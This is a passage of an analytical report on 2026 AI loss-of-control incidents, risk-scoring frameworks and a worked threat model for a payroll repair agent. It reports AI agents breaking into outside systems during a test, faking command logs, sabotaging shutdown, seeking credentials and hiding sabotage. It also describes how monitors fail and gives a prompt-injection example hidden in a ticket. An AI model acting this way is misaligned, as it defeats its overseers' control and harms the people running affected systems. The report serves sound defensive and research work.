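Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Some security specialists read the OpenAI case similarly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment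 had failed as much as security had.

If the configuration had been fixed and the connection closed, the Claude agents would have attacked only simulated systems, which favours Anthropic's reading. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because no setting explains why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

Something close to this experiment happened at OpenAI. The company repaired the known flaw on 5 and 6 July, but agents had found another by 8 July, so the problem was not only one of configuration.

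AISI's case fits that reading least well because the open connection was deliberate. AISI found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, although faulty prompts led some agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution.

Whether any of this was loss of control depends on the definition. The Hugging Face attack qualifies under the EU Code's wording, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents for several days, but not under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues would presumably class it as a deviation, the mildest of their three degrees of loss of control, because nothing disclosed so far suggests losses near $1.4 billion.

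The way the attack ended supports the milder verdict, because the agents never made themselves impossible to stop. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest. OpenAI blocked the test within a day of learning what was happening. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every use of the research model's family, although one more copy turned up on 29 July. But OpenAI lost control because it didn't know that it needed to act, and a more capable group of agents could do far more damage in nine days.

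It is harder to say how common such events are. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected one. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, argued after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that two cases don't establish an industry-wide pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* compared the attack with the 44 incidents METR had already documented, many of them much less serious. Anthropic found its three cases only because it looked back for them, so the number of known incidents depends partly on how many organisations have done the same.

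## Can loss-of-control risk be scored before it happens?

Two projects from 2026 try to measure how close AI systems are to loss of control before it happens. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing scores individual models, while the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a scale of warning levels for AI as a whole. The Tsinghua score ranks models fairly well, at least in simulations, but nobody can convert it into a probability. The warning levels are easier to explain to a government, but their criteria are so loose that the incidents of 2026 could fit several levels.

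### Three factors multiplied together

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, released by the Tsinghua team in November 2026, borrows from criminology the idea that people do harm when motive, ability and weak control coincide. The framework is similar to METR's means, motive and opportunity, as the researchers acknowledge, but it also produces a numerical score.

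They divide three factors into 13 aspects and measure these with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy | Take a dilemma that the model always answers the same way, add a threat to its survival, and see whether the answer changes |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy; cyber capability; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Write code to exploit a flaw in a program, which a grader then runs |
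| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Explain to a monitor why it deleted a script that was in its way |

The researchers average the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiply:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Suppose a model scores 0.5 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion. Its overall score is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. If better safeguards halve the evasion score to 0.2, the overall score also halves, to 0.06. An average of the three factors would fall only from 0.50 to 0.43.

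Multiplying the three factors assumes that loss of control requires all of them, so a zero for any one makes the risk zero. The researchers argue that a model with a strong motive and great ability remains controllable if it can't evade monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert, so the agents didn't need to evade the monitor. The formula has no term for whether people respond to alerts.

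It also gives a score of zero to an agent that has no misaligned motives and obeys its owner, whatever the owner wants, so power concentration is largely outside its scope.

Averaging within each factor creates a different problem. A model that could disable its monitor every time but always failed at the other four kinds of evasion would score only 0.2 for evasion. The 13 models average 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes noticing that a monitor is present. A model with that score would get about 0.14 for evasion from awareness alone, even if it never acted on what it noticed.

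### What the models scored

The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which they consider too low to enable loss of control, but they don't say what score would be high enough. The overall score is also the product of three fractions, so a model that scores about 0.55 on every factor gets only 0.17 overall.

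The component scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities, but Gemini is more prone to failure because it is more likely to evade monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good at recognising when it is being observed but much less likely to act on this. Across the models, average scores for sandbagging (0.18) and sabotage (0.21) are far below the score for awareness.

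For three of the Qwen models, the researchers could turn extended reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models became more capable, but their scores for misaligned motive also rose by 18% to 33%, which a developer measuring only capability would have missed.

### How well did the score predict failures?

Nobody can safely cause a real loss of control to check a prediction, so the researchers built simulations. They wrote five scenarios in each of four risk domains and 20 variations of each scenario, for a total of 400 cases. An agent failed a case if it carried out the dangerous action and got it past an AI monitor. The researchers compared failure rates with scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

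| Domain | Example of a failure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misevolution | An agent preparing to train a model chooses harmful training data | 0.51 |
| Malicious competition | An agent short of memory kills another program and calls it routine | 0.55 |
| Covert scheming | An agent reports destroying a malware sample but keeps a hidden copy | 0.62 |
| Cooperative subversion | An agent tricks a more privileged agent into sharing its access | 0.64 |

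The correlation between each model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. Across all four domains, the correlation for individual model-scenario pairs was 0.57.

These figures are easier to interpret as a choice between two models. If scores and failure rates roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the higher-scoring model also fails more often with probability

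½ + arcsin(r)/π

At 0.84, the score picks out the riskier of two models about 82% of the time. At 0.57, it picks out the riskier of two model-and-scenario pairs about 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the score is useful within these simulations.

### Reasons to doubt the correlation

With only thirteen models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. That interval assumes the models are independent, but five belong to one family. The sample also includes none of the models involved in the summer's incidents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5, so the ranking may not hold for agents as capable as those.

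A more serious problem is that the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects that make up the score. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one kind of evasion. A model that persuades other AI models in the component tests will probably also do well in a scenario where it has to persuade a monitor. The scenarios are a reasonable check on whether the component scores predict behaviour when the aspects are combined, but they can't show whether the 13 aspects are the right ones.

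The summer's incidents suggest that the five motives leave out at least one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, and the list doesn't include a determination to finish a task by any means. Power-seeking is the closest, because the researchers include seeking power as a means to an end.

Some of the tasks are also odd measures of misalignment. One of the two curiosity tests counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, so a shop's agent that asked "which order do you mean?" would get a worse motive score than one that guessed. All ten motive tests are questions or conversations, so they measure what a model writes rather than what it does with tools.

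The simulated failures also don't always show that the agent had its own motive. In the malware scenario, the operator instructed the agent to hide a copy of the malware before deleting the original. An agent that did so was obeying its operator, which is a different danger from an agent deciding by itself to keep malware.

The monitor was GPT-4.1, which is older than most of the models it monitored. The researchers chose it because developers may have to supervise strong models with weaker ones, but a better monitor might have caught many of the failures. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the agent had done anything dangerous. As judge, it was told what to look for and could inspect the agent's environment, which should have helped, but the results would still omit any failures it missed in both roles.

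A model can also score too low because it recognises that it is being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Suppose a model's true factors are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.15. If it recognises the motive tests and answers them well enough to get 0.2 instead of 0.5, its score falls to 0.06, the same as that of the safest model in the study.

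Verma and Tkeshelashvili also describe a test by AISI that partly avoids this problem. Mythos Preview did not start any sabotage when AISI gave it a fresh research task. But when AISI gave it a transcript in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models, and mostly in secret. A short question about motives would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour.

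### Using the score to make a model safer

The score would be useful even as a rough diagnosis if it helped developers decide what to fix. The researchers tried this on Qwen3.5-27B, which failed 32% of the 400 cases. They trained the model on examples of better behaviour, or told the monitor that the model was best at evasion through deception and persuasion. They did not reduce the model's capabilities, because that would also make it less useful.

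| Change | Failure rate | Average on five tests of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.24 |
| Training on the model's worst motive | 28% | 85.18 |
| Training on the three motives that scored above 0.3 | 25% | 85.73 |
| Training on all five motives | 25% | 83.49 |
| Better-informed monitor only | 30% | Model unchanged |
| Training on three motives and a better-informed monitor | 22% | 85.73 |

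Training on three motives reduced failures as much as training on all five, and the model lost much less of its general ability. This is the best evidence that the diagnosis is useful, because the researchers kept the training examples separate from the 400 cases. But the result comes from only one model, which still failed more than a fifth of the cases after the best combination of changes.

The monitor's overall improvement was only two percentage points, or eight cases in 400. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in malicious competition and from 22% to 17% in cooperative subversion. Each domain has the same number of cases, so those two improvements alone should have lowered the average failure rate by about four points. It fell by only two, so failures in the other two domains must have increased on balance. Perhaps looking for deception and persuasion makes a monitor more likely to miss other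 problems. A company that adjusted its monitoring to a model's known weaknesses would need to check for this.

### Indicators and indications

The Institute for Security and Technology's method relies on warning signs instead of model scores. In their February report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted indications and warning, a technique that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest that an attack is coming, then watch for them.

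The method distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is something to watch for, such as an AI system resisting shutdown. An indication is evidence that it has happened, whether in a laboratory or in ordinary use. The report lists seven indicators, and the table gives an indication for each, mostly from the same report.

| Indicator | Meaning | An indication |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Models behaved better when they realised they were in a test |
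| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were open to manipulation, and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | The coding agent that wiped a company's database invented over 4,000 user records |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
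| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or resources beyond what people allowed | Mythos Preview searched for credentials and raised its own permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, after researchers moved the coin |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during use | A study found changes in ChatGPT's behaviour over time |

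The example for resource acquisition comes from Verma and Tkeshelashvili's April article. The February report says that all seven indicators had already appeared, but it doesn't assign any of its 11 groups of cases to resource acquisition.

Some of the cases also have little to do with loss of control. The report includes insecure code among its examples of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers also write insecure code, and people don't treat it as a sign that they are escaping supervision. If ordinary mistakes count as indications of loss of control, there will always be many of them, and an increase will be weak evidence that the risk has grown.

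### The warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the indications to set a level for the world as a whole, much as the British government does for terrorism.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
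| 3, high | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; indications becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in ordinary use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

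The scale's main advantage is that an official can use it without understanding how models work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma said that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can intervene and correct it at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4.

### Which level did 2026 reach?

The February report took no formal position on the current level. In August, after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated the incidents Level 2. It also named five converging behaviours: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation, goal misgeneralisation and scheming.

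Level 2 is hard to reconcile with the February criteria, under which two indicators in one system point to Level 3 and three in one case point to Level 4. The criteria are unclear about whether a level requires all of its conditions or just one. The table applies four of the Level 4 conditions to the Hugging Face attack and the 2025 database deletion. The Hugging Face verdicts are judgements based on the published investigations.

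| Level 4 condition | Hugging Face attack | Wiped database |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread incidents in ordinary use | No, the attack came from a test | No, it was a single case |
| Three or more indicators in one case | Probably | Yes: deception, self-preservation and scheming, according to the February report |
| Strategic concealment | To some extent, as some agents faked records of their commands | Yes, the agent invented data to hide the deletion |
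| Measurable harm | Yes, though limited | Yes, it destroyed live data |

If meeting one condition is enough for Level 4, the world had reached that level before the Institute published its scale, but if all four are necessary, neither case qualifies. A strict reader could even put the Hugging Face attack at Level 1, because the agents were in a controlled test, although they broke into systems outside it.

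Sources also disagree about harm. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the year's incidents as having caused no significant damage. Both could be right, because measurable harm need not be significant. The Institute would have to set a threshold for harm, as Stix and colleagues did at $1.4 billion.

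Asking whether the loss of control was reversible, as Verma does, gives the most sensible answer. Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI eventually stopped them, which is evidence against Level 4. But several indicators appeared together in the same agents, and similar behaviour appeared at different organisations, which fits Level 3 better than Level 2. The Institute could defend its lower assessment on the grounds that the incidents happened in tests rather than ordinary use. That distinction is less reassuring now that developers' tests involve real networks and real victims.

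Later disclosures don't strengthen the case for Level 2. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, which OpenAI suspected were a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection. That month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

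A warning level also depends on how hard people look for incidents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. Nobody noticed the April break-in by Anthropic's agents until July, so an analyst setting the level in May would have missed it. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents are misbehaving less or that they are better at hiding it, and the scale doesn't show which.

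### Can anyone score an event that has never happened?

Sceptics can object that such scores are falsely precise. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, so there is nothing to check a score against. Past safety is very weak evidence. If the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years without one.

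Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept part of this, noting that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen. They also argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make the risk a national priority. That may be right, but neither their levels nor the Tsinghua score can show whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%.

The objection rules out using a score as a probability. That would be misleading even in the simulations, where Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases although no model scored above 0.17. The objection is also a strong reason not to declare a model safe because its score is below some limit. Developers would have an incentive to train their models until they passed, which might lower the score without reducing the danger.

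Ranking models by risk takes less evidence than estimating the chance that one will cause a catastrophe. A company choosing between two models for the same job only needs to know which is more likely to misbehave. A developer can compare a new version with the last one and investigate if evasion has suddenly risen. An outside assessor with time to examine three models out of 13 can start with the highest scores. A mistake in any of these decisions would waste some effort or miss an improvement, which is much less serious than trusting an unsafe model because of its score.

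Some researchers, such as those at Apollo Research, focus on what an agent can access so that they don't have to judge what the model is like inside. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes that defence and intelligence agencies use tests based on their own missions to decide which affordances and permissions to restrict first. This approach is safer for an agency that can restrict its agents heavily. It is less useful when the job requires dangerous access, because the agency then has to choose which model to trust with that access, and a ranking of models would help.

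Researchers could test the Tsinghua score much harder than its creators did. They could publish scores for new models before developers start using them internally, then compare the ranking with the misconduct that monitors record over the following months. The agents would be doing real work rather than tasks designed around the 13 aspects. If the ranking matched the recorded misconduct, companies would have good reason to use it when deciding which agents to watch most closely.

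## How does a security or risk team apply a threat model to an agent it deploys?

A team can build a usable threat model for its own agent by combining parts of several frameworks. For example, a hypothetical company runs payroll software for 3,000 small firms and pays their 60,000 employees on the 28th of each month. Its operations team wants an AI agent to repair routine faults in its cloud systems. The proposed agent would read support tickets and system logs, run any command, hold a credential for the company's cloud account, and start sub-agents to work on parts of a problem.

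### Drawing the system in words

Client firms and the company's own engineers send tickets to the agent. For each ticket, the agent collects the relevant logs and sends them with the ticket to a language model that another company runs. The model replies with either a command for the cloud or an order to start a sub-agent. The result of the command goes back to the model. Administrators write the agent's instructions and set its permissions on a separate console. An on-call engineer watches the agent and can pause it.

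Once the team has drawn the system, it can see that nothing checks the model's reply before it reaches the cloud. Leath and Huang found the same gap in the vast majority of the agent codebases they scanned. The team therefore adds a gateway, an ordinary program that compares each command with a list of rules. If the command passes, the gateway attaches the credential, which the model never receives. It also records the result.

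Next, the team marks the trust boundaries. One is where text from outsiders enters, which happens through logs as well as tickets. If someone types an instruction into the username box on the login page, the system records it in the log of failed logins, and the agent may read it later. Another boundary lies between the agent and its sub-agents, because a sub-agent that has read a malicious log can report the log's contents as a finding. The last boundary surrounds the administrators' console. Teams can easily overlook this boundary because the people drawing the diagram often use the console themselves.

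### How much is at stake?

The team applies Stix and colleagues' test for a high-stakes deployment context on its own, much smaller scale. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread before people can react. The team rates the live system as high-stakes because a fault on the 27th could leave 60,000 people without wages, and the engineers would have only hours to fix it. It rates the test system as low-stakes, since a fault there harms nobody.

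The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, is stricter. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out live payroll. But it also explains how to require human approval before high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents were never used for them.

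Its advice on phased deployment suggests a solution. The payroll company lets the agent act alone on test systems. On live systems, it can only read and propose commands, and an engineer approves each one. The team will allow more autonomy after a few months of good results, but none between the 25th and the 28th.

### Which access does the agent need?

The team lists each affordance, asks whether the job requires it, and narrows the permissions on whatever is left.

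| Affordance | Does the job need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket queue | Yes | The agent reads tickets and adds notes, but an engineer closes them |
| Logs | Yes | It reads logs for the service named in the ticket and can't change or delete any |
| Unrestricted command line | No, twelve commands cover most repairs | The team removes it and puts the twelve commands in the gateway |
| Cloud credential | Yes | The gateway obtains a new one for each ticket, valid for 30 minutes |
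| Payroll records and backups | No | The agent sees only measurements such as database size and speed |
| Sub-agents | Sometimes, to search many logs at once | It may run three at a time; they can only read, and can't start others |
| Open internet | No | The team removes it, and engineers supply any software the agent needs |

The command line and the credential were the most dangerous items in the original proposal. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI system with permission to run arbitrary code can act without its overseer's knowledge, so in practice no human is in the loop. They also warn that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The payroll agent's credential therefore allows neither.

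The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using short-lived credentials and having systems check an agent's authority at every request. In one of their scenarios, an agent that handles support tickets keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses those old decisions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

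The limit on sub-agents prevents a different problem. If every agent could start three others, five rounds would turn one agent into 364.

The agent might also persuade someone to grant it access that the table doesn't allow. A tired engineer who reads "I can fix this in two minutes with database access" may well agree. The company therefore doesn't let on-call engineers widen the agent's permissions.

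The agent will now hand back some tickets that it could have solved. The team should count them and record why each was handed back, because these records are the best evidence for deciding which permission to add later.

### Which control actions would be unsafe?

After restricting the agent, the team also needs to examine the people and programs that control it. It can examine them using STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action.

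| Control action | Missing when needed | Harmful when taken | Badly timed | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves a command | A full disk stops a server overnight | The command deletes the only copy of a file | A restart interrupts the payday run | The approval remains valid after conditions change |
| Engineer pauses the agent | The agent repeats a damaging repair | The pause leaves a database half moved | The pause comes after the damage | Someone restarts the agent before finding the cause |
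| Gateway issues a credential | An urgent repair fails | The credential covers the wrong service | It arrives after another agent has started the same repair | The credential still works after the ticket closes |

Pausing the agent is also risky, because a button that simply kills it could break a working database. The team therefore adds a safe stopping point to each of the twelve commands. The button also has to stop the sub-agents, or they will continue their task unsupervised.

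The table also shows that the approving engineer can't tell from the command alone whether a file is the only copy, so the gateway looks this up and displays it beside the request.

### A hijacked agent

A criminal who has stolen a client's login opens a ticket about slow reports. He adds white text on a white background at the bottom, telling the agent to copy last night's backup to an outside address so that "support" can examine it.

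Security engineers call a trusted agent a confused deputy when someone with few privileges tricks it into doing what they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the logs will look legitimate, because the agent acts under its own identity.

The trick could have worked in the original design, but now the agent can't read backups and the gateway blocks outside addresses. The criminal could still misuse the permitted commands, for example by getting the agent to restart the same server all day, so the gateway also limits restarts to two per server per day.

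An equally ordinary request can lead to damage. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table*, a security vendor illustrates prompt injection with the case of an agent that closed a ticket and deleted a table from a live database. The vendor has an interest in the problem, but the payroll agent would have been exposed to the same kind of failure.

The payroll agent also starts every ticket with an empty memory, so that a successful injection can't carry over to later work.

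### An agent that oversteps to finish its task

Three months later, the team lets the agent delete temporary files on live servers without approval, up to 10 gigabytes at a time. On the 20th, a server fills up an hour before a client needs its reports. The agent has to free 30 gigabytes, so it deletes 10 gigabytes three times. Some of the deleted files contain half-finished pay calculations that another program had stored in the temporary folder.

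Nobody attacked the agent, and the gateway correctly passed every command. The mistake was limiting each deletion instead of the total, so the team now sets one limit for the whole ticket.

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't remove its reason to look for another route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. They recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The payroll team writes this into the agent's instructions and counts a ticket as completed if the agent hands it back with a clear explanation. That should help, but some agents at AISI overstepped even with adequate instructions.

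### An administrator with private ends

An administrator's brother, who runs a firm that competes with one of the clients, wants to know what that client pays its staff. The administrator gives the agent permission to read the client's records and adds a line to its instructions asking for a summary of salaries. The agent produces the summary as instructed. The administrator then copies it, reverses both changes and deletes the log entries.

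The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a milder version of this case. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install security patches and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Checking who gave the order would stop him, but it wouldn't stop the payroll administrator, who is authorised to give the agent orders.

The company therefore requires two people to approve any change to the agent's instructions or permissions:

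1. The administrator writes out the exact change, the reason for it and when it should expire.
2. The gateway chooses a second approver from another team, who doesn't report to him.
3. Both sign the same text, and the gateway applies only that text, so he can't alter it afterwards.
4. The gateway records the request, both signatures and everything the agent then does.

The second approver won't always pay attention. If he reads only half the requests properly, and the administrator needs two dishonest changes, both will get through about a quarter of the time. The company therefore needs a log that the administrator can't alter, so that it has another chance to catch him later.

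The log goes to a separate cloud account for which no administrator has a password. The account accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones for a year. Each entry also carries a fingerprint, which a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n, and H is a function that turns any text into a short code, which changes if the text changes even slightly. If the administrator edits entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones will no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the gateway sends the latest one to the company's outside auditor each hour.

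Emergencies are the weak point. If the system fails at 3 a.m. and only one administrator is awake, he has to be able to act. The company lets him act alone for 30 minutes, but doing so alerts the security lead, who reviews every such case the next morning.

Two-person approval also fails if the approvers collude or if one boss can give orders to both. A chief executive could do that, so the auditor should report to the board.

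### Who stops the agent, and when?

For each scenario, the team writes down what would reveal it, how to stop it and who is responsible.

| Scenario | Warning sign | Stop procedure | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | It requests a command or address unrelated to the ticket | Revoke the credential, stop the agent and its sub-agents, keep the ticket as evidence, and search for the same text elsewhere | The on-call engineer, who needs nobody's permission |
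| Agent that oversteps | It repeatedly stays just under a limit, or tries another route after a refusal | Block new commands, let the current one reach its safe stopping point, and restore the files | The operations manager, because the on-call engineer may want the ticket finished |
| Dishonest administrator | Someone grants and withdraws a permission on the same day, or uses emergency access without an emergency | Suspend his login and the agent's credential together, without warning him, and copy the log | The security lead, who doesn't report to the head of operations |

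Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. If an agent is hijacked, the engineer therefore revokes its credential before investigating.

They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a company has to set its own. The payroll team decides that the agent will be stopped automatically if it tries even once to send data outside the company. If it takes three actions in a row at more than 90% of a limit, the operations manager gets an alert.

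In June 2026, OpenAI staff received an alert during a test and let the test continue. Having a named person and a clear threshold addresses that failure, but the team still needs to practise the procedure. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, and a customer can run a simple version. Once a quarter, the security lead can plant a harmless ticket that imitates a malicious one and measure how long the agent keeps running.

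### What risk remains, and who accepts it?

The team can make a rough estimate of the risk from hijacking. Suppose the agent reads 24,000 tickets a year, one in 8,000 contains hostile instructions, the model follows one in three of those, and the gateway fails to stop one in 20 of the resulting actions. The expected number of successful attacks is then

24,000 × 1/8,000 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 0.05 a year

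or about one every 20 years. All of these figures are guesses, and the last is the least reliable, because an attacker can keep trying until he learns what the gateway allows. If the gateway failed half the time, the company should expect a successful attack every two years. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which guess to test first.

The team has even less basis for estimating how often the agent will overstep, because it can't inspect how the developer trained the model. It records the rate as unknown rather than inventing a number. It also records that two administrators might collude and that the model might have a disposition no test has found.

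A named person or committee then has to accept each risk. The chief operating officer accepts the first two, since she can pay for more safeguards or withdraw the agent. The board's audit committee accepts the risk of a dishonest administrator, because any executive might be involved. The operations manager should not accept any of them, because his team benefits from faster repairs. Each acceptance expires after six months.

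Stix and colleagues advise repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes, so the payroll team specifies which events trigger an early review of its threat model.

| Change | What the team does again |
|---|---|
| New base model, including an update under the old name | Returns all live work to human approval and repeats the exercises |
| New tool | Adds it to the drawing and checks what it makes possible in combination with the others |
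| Wider permission | Reviews the limits and the unsafe control actions |
| New source of text, such as chat messages | Redraws the trust boundaries |
| New task, such as correcting payments | Rates the deployment context again |

A change to the base model is the easiest to miss, because the developer can make it without the company doing anything. The team should ask the developer for a fixed version and for notice before replacing it.

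### Threat models inside the software pipeline

Engineers may add a tool to an agent and forget to tell the security team, so the threat model gradually stops matching the real system. Leath and Huang call this gap "the real enemy". Their proposal, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2026, aims to catch such changes automatically by building MAESTRO into the pipeline, the series of automatic checks that new code passes before it goes live.

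Their method uses TITO, a free program that Leath created. It searches an agent's code for calls to a language model, lists of tools, loops and memory. It assigns what it finds to MAESTRO's layers and traces how data could travel between them.

Leath and Huang tried TITO on a representative assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most serious threat was an exposed password for the model's service, which an ordinary scanner would also have caught. The more interesting result was a complete route from a user's message, through the model, to every powerful tool. Four of the findings looked minor individually because each was a single missing check, but together they meant that nothing checked a user's text on its way to the database.

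TITO can run whenever an engineer proposes a change. It posts its findings beside the proposed code and can block the change if a threat is severe enough. It can also compare the new version with the old one and report only new threats, so engineers don't reread the same warnings. If a payroll engineer added "delete disk" to the gateway's twelve commands, he might see the resulting threats before the command went live.

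The team can hardly avoid comparing new findings with earlier ones. Leath and Huang say that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, so a rule that blocked any agent with critical findings would block all of these agents. Because reporting only new threats leaves out the old ones, the team has to keep those in its record of residual risk and review them there.

The scanner would miss several of the changes that matter most to the payroll company. It covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers in depth, and it checks only code, so it wouldn't detect a permission that an administrator changes on the console or a new model served under an old name. An administrator who can edit the pipeline's settings could also turn the scanner off, so those settings need two-person approval too.

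All the evidence comes from the makers of the tool and the framework. They report that developers began adding checks earlier once new threats appeared beside their code, but they give no measurements. They also don't say how many threats TITO misses or how many of its warnings are false. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, which is a lot for a small team to read.

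### How far does the government guidance go?

NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced the joint guidance on 30 April, and CISA (2026) followed on 1 May. The guidance is not legally binding. It groups the risks of agents under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The accountability category covers the difficulty of finding out which of several agents caused a mistake.

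The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend threat modelling before deployment, using OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They acknowledge that existing lists concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, so they also recommend STPA, its security version, and a related method for investigating incidents. The payroll team used a similar mix, and the guidance gives a team some official backing for considering risks that don't come from attackers.

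To protect evidence, the guidance also calls for agents that can't write to their own logs, human review of any request to delete records, and several independent monitoring systems that check one another. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring, logging, and ways to interrupt or halt agents.

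Its main practical weakness is its length. The agencies list more than 100 practices and don't rank them. A small company can't adopt them all at once, so it needs a threat model to choose among them. The payroll team would start with the gateway, the short-lived credentials and the separate log, because each of these limits the damage in at least two of its scenarios.

Some of the practices also rely on agents to supervise other agents. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack, so agreement among agents looks like weak evidence that an action is safe, especially if they all run on the same model.

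The guidance recommends separating duties among agents, for example by having one read and another act. It doesn't recommend that two people approve an action. A company that followed the guidance closely could still let one administrator change the agent's instructions, approve the result and edit the logs.

### How many organisations do any of this?

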